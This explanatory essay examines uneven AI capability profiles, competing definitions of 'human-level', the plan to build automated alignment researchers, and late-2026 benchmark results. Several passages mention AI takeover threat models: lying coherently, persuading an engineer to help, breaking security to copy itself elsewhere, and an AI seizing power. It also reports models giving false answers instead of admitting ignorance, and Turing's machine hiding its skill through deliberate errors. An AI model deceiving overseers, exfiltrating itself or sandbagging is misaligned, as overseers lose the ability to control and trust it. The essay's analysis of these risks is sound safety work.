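# Uneven AI skills and the safety of a "human-level" AI research assistant

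## What does "human-level" mean when an AI's skills are uneven?

"Human-level AI" usually means an artificial intelligence system that can do roughly what a person can do. People use the phrase to mark a stage of AI progress, and some AI developers have stated a goal of building a "human-level" AI researcher that would help make later, stronger systems safe. The phrase works well enough for a single skill such as chess, where a program can be compared with a human player, but it works badly for a whole system because an AI system's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can now also write code and operate other software. Such a model can recall facts from more fields than anyone could study in a lifetime and still fail at a task a human colleague would find routine.

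### Capability profiles and the jagged frontier

A capability profile shows how well a system does on each of a list of skills, compared with people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, illustrate its use with a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict the result at any height. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts helps much less, because the coach doesn't know how high those bars were. A single overall test score for an AI system has the same defect. Employers rarely need profiles of people's basic skills, because nearly all adult applicants share the same powers of perception, reasoning and communication, so an interview can go straight to special skills. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can't assume such a common foundation in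 an AI system.

Every profile depends on which skills are listed. Prunty and colleagues use 18 capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes ten, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would rate a system on each by the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the range of human mental abilities.) For a research assistant, the list should contain research-relevant skills: recall, coding, designing experiments and judging which ideas deserve work.

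Jaggedness is unevenness in a capability profile, with great strengths next to weaknesses that people would not expect. The image became common through Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, who ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some of the consultants could use GPT-4, the strongest model of that spring, and some could not. About half of the 758 worked on product development, a set of 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well. There the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than the control group. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly, and there the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Both assignments were ordinary consulting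 work. The "frontier" is the line between what AI does well and what it does not, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard can lie on opposite sides of it. (The related phrase "jagged intelligence" goes back to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).)

The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, so their experiment measured the harm from misjudging what GPT-4 can do. It could not show how often GPT-4's abilities differ from what people expect. It also scored people working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, so it can't replace a measured profile of the model's own skills.

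### Four readings of one profile

An AI is human-level at a particular skill if it is as good as a competent human professional. There is no equally clear definition for a whole system. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists what is missing: an agreed comparison group, set of tasks and way of adding abilities together, and a fixed budget of resources. People fill these gaps in different ways, often without saying so. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, discusses several of the resulting meanings, and four are worth distinguishing.

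Take an invented research assistant with five skills, where 100 is the level of a competent professional at that skill.

| Skill | Score |
|---|---|
| Recall of the literature | 400 |
| Writing code | 200 |
| Analysing results | 120 |
| Designing experiments | 80 |
| Research judgment | 40 |

Research judgment, which many researchers call taste, is the ability to tell which questions, experiments and results matter.

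**At least human at every skill.** The assistant fails because two of its scores are below 100. On this reading, only the weakest skill matters, so the assistant would still fail if its recall score rose from 400 to 4,000.

**Human on average.** The plain average of the five scores is 168, so the assistant passes with room to spare. But this verdict is fragile. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI systems on ten domains of ability, each worth at most 10% of the total, so that no amount of extra knowledge can make up for a missing memory. If one caps the invented scores at 100 in the same way, the average drops to 84 and the assistant fails. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that even a capped average lets strong domains hide very weak ones, and turns to a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

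M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s are the scores and n is their number. With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For the uncapped profile, the average is 168 at p = 1, 125 at p = 0 (the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as p nears zero) and 94 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches 40, the score of the weakest skill, which matches the first reading. Real scores can spread even more widely. Fourati took the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, and got 58% with the plain average, 16% with the geometric mean and roughly zero with the harmonic mean. The last two are so low largely because the model scored zero on storing long-term memories.

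An AI could be called human-level if it is **worth as much as a human worker**, but its worth depends on the buyer. A laboratory whose experienced scientists choose the questions and leave the coding and analysis to the assistant might pay a researcher's salary for it. A laboratory with nobody to supply that judgment would get fast, well-coded answers to questions that do not matter, and would pay little. AI Impacts uses a microscope to illustrate a deeper problem: companies will pay more for one than for a worker, so by this measure a microscope is already superhuman. A system's worth is almost no evidence of whether it can plan or deceive, the abilities that matter for safety.

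"Human-level" can mean **able to do one named job**. The assistant qualifies as a research engineer, who mostly needs recall, coding and analysis, but not as the head of a research project. This is the first reading with a shorter list of skills, and it is the most useful of the four as long as the list includes every skill the job requires. If the list leaves out judgment because somebody else supplies it, it describes a different job.

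Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, suggests that people should perhaps avoid "human-level" altogether, because the word implies a humanlike balance of abilities that no AI is likely to have. That seems too strict, since the word does no harm when it describes a single skill or when the speaker says what it means for the AI as a whole.

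### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

An AI is superhuman at a specific skill if it is clearly better at it than the best people. This judgment, too, depends on the task, the comparison group and the cost.

How far an AI can exceed human level depends partly on the task. Anyone can learn to play perfect noughts and crosses, so no machine can be superhuman at it. But Arbital notes that a computer can be billions of times faster than a person at arithmetic.

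The comparison group matters as much. Arbital's history of computer chess puts a home computer of 1991 about level with a strong amateur. The same machine would have easily beaten a beginner and lost to a master. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which is sensible for everyday abilities but lenient for research. If fewer than one adult in a hundred has ever designed a machine learning experiment, a system could reach the 99th percentile at designing them and still produce designs that a competent professional would find poor. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

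AI Impacts asks whether a system that reproduces a person's work for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level. It hardly does for the labour market, but it may well count when assessing whether a system could do serious damage, since one copy could be enough. A research assistant raises both issues because people hope to run a great many copies of it.

### The plan for a human-level alignment researcher

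The choice of reading matters because a plan for alignment research depends on it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does this research with little human direction. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed that people could aim for a "minimum viable product" instead of solving the whole alignment problem themselves. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike used it to mean an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. He thought such a system need not be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. He also thought that people often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with it.

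A year later this became company policy. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, step by step. The company gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then.

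The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips.

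The team ended, but Leike took the idea to Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic had agents built on its model Claude work on one alignment problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and closed 23% of the performance gap that weak supervision leaves. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. The models in the test were small, and the agents could check their score as they worked. Anthropic's alignment researchers therefore call automated research "already practical" for problems whose results can be graded, and they think the new bottleneck is designing good tests. On the one-named-job reading, an automated alignment researcher already exists for one kind of problem.

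In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith keeps Leike's term but sets a much higher standard. He applies it to AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. This is the every-skill reading, with the best people in place of competent ones. Hardly any human researcher would meet this standard, since the best experimenter in a field is seldom also its best theorist and its best programmer. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* makes the general point that no human has reached human level if the term means best at everything.

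Carlsmith aims this high partly because work on making AI more capable may become automated and very fast, and safety work that still depends on slow, scarce human labor would then fall behind. A system that meets this bar should also be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and people might be able to build only the former unaided, then need its help to build the latter. Carlsmith does not require people to leave the process. They could keep checking the work and step in only when they find a problem.

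If AI takes over 90% of the work and people must still do the other 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. At 99% the ceiling is a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. Leike gave similar figures in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, soon after the OpenAI announcement. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which probably need the system's weakest skills. A laboratory that wants the full benefit will therefore keep working until those skills are good enough too.

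Carlsmith's phrase "at or above" sets a minimum but no maximum. AI Impacts expects that the first machine to match people at every skill will be far better than they are at many. Filan asked Leike whether it was a problem if the automated researcher was superhuman at some of its tasks, since chat models already surpassed anyone in breadth of knowledge. Leike replied that knowing many facts "isn't particularly scary". Leike thought the skills to watch were lying coherently, persuading an engineer to help the system, and breaking security to copy itself elsewhere. Whether these arrive before or after the skills that research needs was, in Leike's view, an empirical question. The safety of the plan therefore depends on what else the system can do by the time its weakest research skill reaches human level, which the term "human-level" doesn't specify.

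## Why would some skills be superhuman before the weakest is human-level?

When an AI system reaches human level at one skill after another, it can keep improving at the early ones while it catches up on the late ones. By the time it is human-level at the last, it may be far past human level at the first. For a research assistant, the argument runs as follows:

1. To carry out research on its own, an assistant must be at least human-level at every research-relevant skill.
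2. AI reaches human level at these skills at different times.
3. After reaching human level at a skill, AI goes on improving at it.
4. The wait for the weakest skill is long enough for AI to overtake the best people, and not just competent professionals, at some of the other skills.
5. So an assistant that can carry out research on its own will be superhuman at some of the skills it uses.

If skills reach human level at different times and keep improving, the earlier ones will have some surplus, which is how far they are above human level when the weakest skill reaches it. This surplus could be small. If an assistant matched professional programmers in March and professional judgment in May, it would probably be only slightly better than a professional at programming in May. Most of the disagreement is about how long the weakest skill takes to catch up and how fast the strong skills improve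 in the meantime.

The argument also assumes that the skills belong to one system, or to several that work together. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel describes a common picture of AI progress in which machines overtake people task by task. For example, a program first beats the best human at chess in one year, and another program first matches a typical person at recognising certain images in a different year. That supports the premise that skills arrive at different times, but neither program can do the other's task, so neither has a surplus in the relevant sense. Language models changed this, because a single model does many tasks and can call on other programs for the rest.

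### From Turing's sums to MIRI's "strange mix"

Computers have had uneven skills from the start. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could set a few sums and recognize the machine by its "deadly accuracy", and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, a witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A man pretending to be a machine would be caught at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate.

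A machine that could do well in Turing's game would therefore have been better than people at arithmetic, and hiding this would have helped it in the game. So a test of how closely a machine resembles a person is a poor way to find superhuman skills.

AI Impacts claimed, on a page first published in 2014 and last revised in 2022, that the first machine to match people at every skill will be far better than them at many. It also warned that what people predict about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. Grace (2015) gave the reason for the first claim in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, a short post for the same project. If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many will be well past human level by the time the last one reaches it. Grace, like Turing, used arithmetic as an example.

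In the 2023 interview with Leike, Filan remarked that AI systems are seldom exactly human-level at anything, and that chat models were worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. The chips that run a language model add numbers perfectly, but the model has learned from text and produces a sum much as it produces a sentence. A developer can fix this by giving the model a calculator. Still, for a while the most capable AI systems were weak at a skill that had been the obvious example of machine superiority for decades. The history of computing is therefore a poor guide to which research skills will come first.

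*When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to skills that a task does not require. When an AI first reaches human level at everything a task needs, it should already be well above human level at some of those skills and still below it at a good share of all others. For example, an AI with every skill a research assistant needs might be hopeless at running a meeting. The post points out that such a weakness is reassuring only if the AI would need the missing skill to cause harm. It proposes replacing the single "human-level" threshold with several, such as the point at which AI can speed up AI research and the point at which it could threaten to seize power.

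An earlier post by the same author, *Can the AI afford to wait*, suggests that the first AI able to take over might be superhuman at many mental tasks and well below human level at many others. The author sees some good news in this, because people could exploit the AI's weaknesses.

The best-known recent statement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) advises readers to stop thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It says to expect weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range. MIRI differs from Grace over timing. Grace's argument works even if each skill improves slowly, provided the last one reaches human level late enough. MIRI expects AI to surpass people at each skill almost as soon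 as it can perform it at all, so even a short wait for the last skill would leave others far above human level.

### A worked example

The longer a skill keeps improving after it reaches human level, the further above that level it will be when the weakest skill gets there. As an invented example, suppose an assistant needs four skills and each becomes twice as good every year. Recall reaches human level in year 0, coding in year 2, experiment design in year 4 and research judgment in year 6. The table shows each skill as a multiple of human level.

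| Skill | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Coding | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Experiment design | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| Research judgment | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |

In year 6 the assistant is human-level at every skill for the first time. It is also 64 times human level at recall, 16 times at coding and 4 times at experiment design. The general rule is

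surplus = 2^(g × (T − c))

where c is the year in which the skill reached human level, T is the year in which the weakest skill did, and g is the number of doublings a year in between. Only the product of pace and waiting time matters. If every skill still crossed in the same year but took two years to double, recall would end at 8 times human level instead of 64, exactly as it would if the wait were half as long.

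These surpluses are superhuman only if they exceed the gap between competent professionals and the best people. If the best people are eight times as good at each skill, the assistant of year 6 is superhuman at recall and coding, but only as good as a very strong human researcher at experiment design.

The definition of "human-level" can change the date by more than four years. The assistant becomes human-level after about 1.6 years by a plain average of the four multiples, almost entirely because of its recall. It does so in year 3 by the geometric mean, and in year 6 if every skill must be human-level.

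Now suppose that developers find a way to speed up judgment. It still starts six doublings below human level but gains two a year, so it crosses in year 3. The assistant is still incomplete then, because experiment design is at half the human level. Experiment design crosses last, in year 4, when recall is 16 times human level and both coding and judgment are 4 times. This cuts the largest surplus from 64 to 16. Speeding up judgment further would not reduce it, because experiment design would still cross in year 4. To bring the surplus in recall down to 2, developers would have to get all three of the other skills to human level by year 1.

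Cost can lengthen the wait. Grace thinks AI able to reproduce human thinking at any price could plausibly arrive years before AI that does so for the price of a human. Suppose the assistant costs 16 times a researcher's salary to run in year 6, and the cost then halves every year. A laboratory that waits until the assistant costs no more than a researcher will get it in year 10, when its recall is 1,024 times human level. A richer laboratory, or a government, could have it in year 6, when its recall is closer to human level.

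People who follow only the weakest skill will be late to notice any of this. In year 5 of the original example, judgment is at half the human level, so they would say the assistant is not yet human-level, although its recall is already 32 times a professional's. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a note by Dominic Coey, argues that when skills are very uneven, an AI whose worst performance matches people's will be far beyond them on average and at its best. Coey therefore calls worst performance a lagging indicator of how far AI has come, and says that using it this way is "closer to the opposite of caution", although it usually passes for caution. Coey accepts that judging an AI by its worst performance makes sense where one failure can do terrible harm, as when a chatbot sets off a psychosis. Every model so far has made basic mistakes at something, so progress looks slow to people who watch the mistakes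 and fast to those who watch the best results.

The multiples in the table are only a rough guide. "64 times human" has a fairly clear meaning for recall, where one could count how many papers a system can summarise correctly, but not for judgment. One could compare the share of chosen projects that succeed, the value of the best project, or the time saved by dropping bad ones early, and each would give a different multiple. The crossing dates are better defined, because checking whether an AI has reached professional level at judgment requires only a comparison, such as whether its choices turn out as well as a professional's. Researchers could therefore measure the wait in years even for skills whose surplus they can't express as a number.

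### How long a wait should one expect?

The example assumed a wait of six years. A simple model shows roughly what the wait depends on. In this model, the year in which AI reaches human level at each skill is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same average for every skill and a standard deviation of s years. About two thirds of the dates then fall within s years of the average. If the dates are independent, the expected gap between the first and the last is about 1.7s for three skills, 2.3s for five and 3.1s for ten, which is a standard result in statistics.

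The wait grows slowly with the number of skills, and going from three skills to ten less than doubles it. The spread of the dates, s, matters more because the wait is proportional to it.

The dates are probably not independent. More computing power or a better training method would bring many skills forward together. Let r be the correlation between any two crossing dates, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. One can then write the date for skill i as

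date = average + s × (√r × Z + √(1 − r) × e)

where Z is a shared influence, the same for every skill, and e is an influence peculiar to skill i, both drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The shared part moves all the dates by the same number of years, so it drops out when one subtracts the first date from the last. Only the second part remains, and the expected gap is the earlier figure multiplied by √(1 − r). With s set at two years, this gives the following gaps in years.

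| Number of skills | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes less than a third of the gap, and only a very high correlation makes it small. If five skills double every year and the gap is 4.7 years, the earliest skill is about 25 times human level when the last one reaches human level. With a gap of 1.5 years, it is less than 3 times human level, which for many skills is within the range of talented people.

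The value of s is easy to misjudge because wide error bars on AI forecasts are not evidence of a long wait between skills. A forecaster may be unsure by five years either way about when AI will master each skill, mostly because nobody knows how fast AI as a whole will progress. If this shared uncertainty makes up 96% of the variance, then r is 0.96 and the expected gap for five skills is 2.3 years, not the 11.6 years one would get by treating the dates as independent.

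Researchers have found that AI systems' scores on different tests tend to rise together, but this does not mean the skills will reach human level together. In the worked example, all four skills double every year, and recall still ends up 64 times ahead. To close the gap, the late skills have to improve faster than the early ones.

The model leaves out two things that would make the gap longer. First, it gives every skill the same average date, although few people would expect recall and research judgment to arrive in the same year on average, and any known difference in averages widens the expected gap. Second, its normal distribution makes very late dates rare. A skill that needs a breakthrough nobody knows how to produce could arrive much later than that distribution predicts, while every other skill keeps improving.

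### Is there room above human level?

An AI can't far exceed human professionals at a skill if they are already close to the best possible performance. This is more common than one would guess from the table of multiples. If a competent researcher recalls 80% of the standard results in a field, perfect recall is only 1.25 times as good. If a quarter of a professional's chosen projects succeed, flawless judgment would at most quadruple that share. The large multiples come from measures with no nearby limit, such as how many fields a system knows or how fast it writes code.

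MIRI gives several reasons to expect plenty of room above human level. People are far from the best possible at some core scientific skills, such as mental arithmetic, and evolution did not shape the brain for science. Evolution also worked under constraints that do not apply to machines. A larger brain needs a wider birth canal, which can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright. An AI developer, however, can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

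These reasons are strong for speed and memory but weaker for judgment. A transistor's switching speed has little bearing on whether a system can tell a good research question from a bad one. MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times faster would not make technology advance 10,000 times faster, because tests take time. A research assistant may design an experiment in seconds but still have to wait three weeks for it to run before learning whether the design was any good.

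So ceilings limit how far some skills can exceed human level, probably including some that would reach that level late anyway. They do little to limit recall and coding, which should reach it first if the argument is right.

### How quickly does AI move past people?

A MIRI essay claims that AI vastly outstrips any human at X "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)". Its main example is Go, where it reports that AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player in three days.

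In August 2025, a commenter on the version of the essay posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the claim seemed false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping online. The commenter thought it was mostly true for Go only if "doing Go at all" meant beating one of the top thousand professionals, a standard the commenter considered cherry-picked. The commenter also asked whether "very soon" really meant "typically within 10 years, often within just a few years".

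Another commenter, who defended the essay's basic point, called the wording hyperbolic and supplied rough dates:

| Task | Comparable to people, or able to do it at all | Far beyond people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2009 | 2017 | 8 |
| Chess | mid-1960s | about 40 years later | 40 |
| Recognising a dog in a picture | 2012 | about 2017 | 5 |

The same commenter thought that AI had been roughly comparable to people at essays and coding since about 2020 and was still so in 2025. (AI has improved a great deal at coding and mathematics since then, so the objection is a record of how long it had stayed near human level by August 2025, not of where it stands now.)

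If these dates are about right, MIRI's sentence is wrong as written. The argument about uneven skills still holds, because it depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it at a strong skill, compared with how long the weakest skill takes to catch up to human level. If the weakest skill took six more years and progress was steady, AI would by then have gone the whole way in recognising dogs, three quarters of the way in Go and about a seventh of the way in chess. How far a strong skill ends up above human level therefore depends on whether it progresses more like image recognition, which would put it far above, or more like chess, which would leave it only slightly above.

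The time AI takes to overtake the best people also depends on the starting point. The eight years for Go begin when programs could play passably, while MIRI's single year begins at the level of the weakest professionals. The objector had reason to call the higher standard cherry-picked as a definition of playing Go "at all". But the competent professional is the natural standard for a research assistant, because a laboratory won't hand over its work to a system that merely writes code "at all". By that standard, the time is shorter than the table suggests, at least in Go.

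The commenter who supplied the dates added an example that strengthens the argument. Suppose a job requires recognising dogs with an error rate below 10%, and skilled people have a rate of about 5%. The best image program of 2012 was not good enough, but its successors of 2014 or 2015 may have been. Once a program met the standard, it was also faster and cheaper than any person and never got tired. An AI can therefore be faster and cheaper than people as soon as it matches the quality of their work, even if that quality then hardly improves for years. For an assistant that runs in thousands of copies, this advantage in speed and cost may matter more than any later gain in quality.

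The exchange also included a milder version of MIRI's claim, that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. A third commenter replied that this complicates the case for expecting disaster. On this view, AIs roughly as good as people at broad skills, such as software engineering and AI research, might exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones. People could then study them, learn when they misbehave and use them for safety research. The commenter thought a three-year window like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay doubted that anyone could predict what such a window would look like, and considered the hopeful stories about it far-fetched.

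An AI in the window would be "roughly as good as people" only if its skills reached human level at about the same time. In the worked example, an AI that has just become human-level at experiment design already has 16 times human recall and 4 times human coding ability, but is still poor at judgment. People would have an AI to study and put to work, as the third commenter hopes, but some of its skills would already be the kind that MIRI worries about.

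### Does the weakest skill have to arrive?

Which skill reaches human level last depends on which skills are counted. Coey suggests that science may not be the last human activity that AI masters. AI has already matched or overtaken people at several abilities that evolution favoured in our ancestors, such as recognising faces and producing language, and scientific taste may be another. *On Jaggedness* describes a hypothetical AI that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers from what physicists knew in 1904 but would still lose to the best human at selling business software. If science does not come last, an assistant would reach human level at every research skill well before it matched people at everything. At that point, its stronger skills would exceed human level by less than those of a machine that had matched people at every skill.

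One research skill might never reach human level. A commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggests that superintelligence, if it comes, may come through systems that always remain obviously subhuman in some respects. In that case, the assistant that the argument describes would never exist, but an incomplete one would keep improving. If judgment stayed at half the human level while recall kept doubling every year, recall would be 64 times human level in year 6 and more than a thousand times in year 10. A laboratory could use such an assistant throughout if its own scientists supplied the missing judgment, and nobody would ever have a reason to call the assistant human-level.

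## How uneven are the research skills of AI systems in late 2026?

Current AI systems are far ahead of people at some research skills and behind them at others. No single study covers all of these skills, so the evidence comes from separate tests, each with its own tasks, models and human comparison. Most of the results here date from the second half of 2026 and may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the skills AI research draws on are also getting harder to measure.

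### Code, calculation, mathematics and recall

AI systems are most clearly superhuman in how fast they write code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. With one engineer supervising, Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could type. Translation is a favourable case because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

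Coding involves more than speed, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where its research agents remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These figures show that "coding" is too broad to be one line in a capability profile, although without a human score for comparison they don't show whether the agents are below professional level at such work.

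The evidence is better for well-defined calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. Most of the 50 problems in the final set would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. Five AI agents each attempted the set once, with web access and the ability to run code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under three dollars a problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five, GLM 5.3, solved 21. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

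Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. One problem was to redo a published black-hole calculation in four dimensions instead of five, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The test scored only final answers. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used detailed marking schemes that also covered the steps of the argument, and the results were much lower. Five models fully solved between 49% and 68% of 63 problems that asked them to derive a published result, and between 19% and 74% of 43 problems with altered assumptions. Tools helped most of the models on the second set, but conceptual errors and gaps in the argument remained. The two studies used different problems and probably different models, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that AI is better at reaching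 the right answer than at justifying it.

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond routine work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Brute search can sometimes find counterexamples, but these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

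It is harder to compare models with experts on breadth of recall, because a fair test would have to give both the same questions from many fields and let neither look anything up. TheoPhysEval comes close to such a test, but only for models. The researchers reran its 50 problems with web search switched off, and Astra and Opus 5.5 each still solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, which the models must have memorised. Chandra and colleagues think a person could not even understand the notation in one problem without looking up the paper it comes from. The set ranges from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it.

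That is physicists' judgment rather than a measurement, since nobody took the whole set as an exam. It is still safe to call the breadth of recall superhuman, because a person would have to specialize in about a dozen fields to match it, which physicists do not do in their careers.

### Easy questions, images and unknown answers

The best AI models still make mistakes on questions that test skills people take for granted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 easy questions, six times each. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and those in a group differed only in details such as names or layout. The top five models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On that measure, the same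 five models averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, reached 73.7%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong 2.2% of the time. If those errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its errors came from the same few questions, which it tended to fail on every try. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

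The exam shows that strong models still fail at things most people find easy, which is jaggedness in the plain sense, but it does not prove that the best models are less consistent than people. Four people each tried one question from every group, with pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time. That figure overstates their accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every group in which fewer than three of the four succeeded. They did not test whether people could get 16 in a row. A person who made random errors at that rate would manage it about one time in five, but real people's errors are not random, so the true figure could be much higher. The questions are also a biased sample, because each was included only if at least one mid-2026 model got it wrong.

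The evidence for a weakness in vision is more convincing. Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues compared types of question, people did best on images and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Letting a model reason for longer hardly helped on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 67% to 70% on the visual groups, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on the mathematical ones.

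Other tests of vision give mixed results on how bad the weakness is. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), from July, the best of six models solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while three people averaged 96%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in that test. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), from November, the best score for reading text in images is still 45.3%. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, 62% of the counting questions were never solved by any of the eight models in three runs. But in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra beat people at spatial judgments, scoring 94.2% against 87.2% on relations, such as which object is closer, and 85.6% against 71.3% on which objects count as near. That comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Models' visual skills seem to be uneven,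 with counting and reading the weakest.

A research assistant can often avoid these low points by working from the data behind a chart instead of the picture, but it can't so easily avoid the need to recognize what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In late October the company put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

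Suppose a model fails to answer 30 out of 100 questions correctly. If it gives false answers to 59% of those 30, it gives about 18 false answers and declines to answer the other 12. At a rate of 4%, it gives about one false answer. Current systems do not all share this weakness, so it matters which model a laboratory picks. The model with the highest rate here is also among the strongest at science.

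A model's wide recall can itself cause errors. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model overlooked a changed detail and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Similarly, in TheoPhysEval, Opus 5.5 used starting data from a published paper instead of the different data given in the problem.

### Two tests of research judgment

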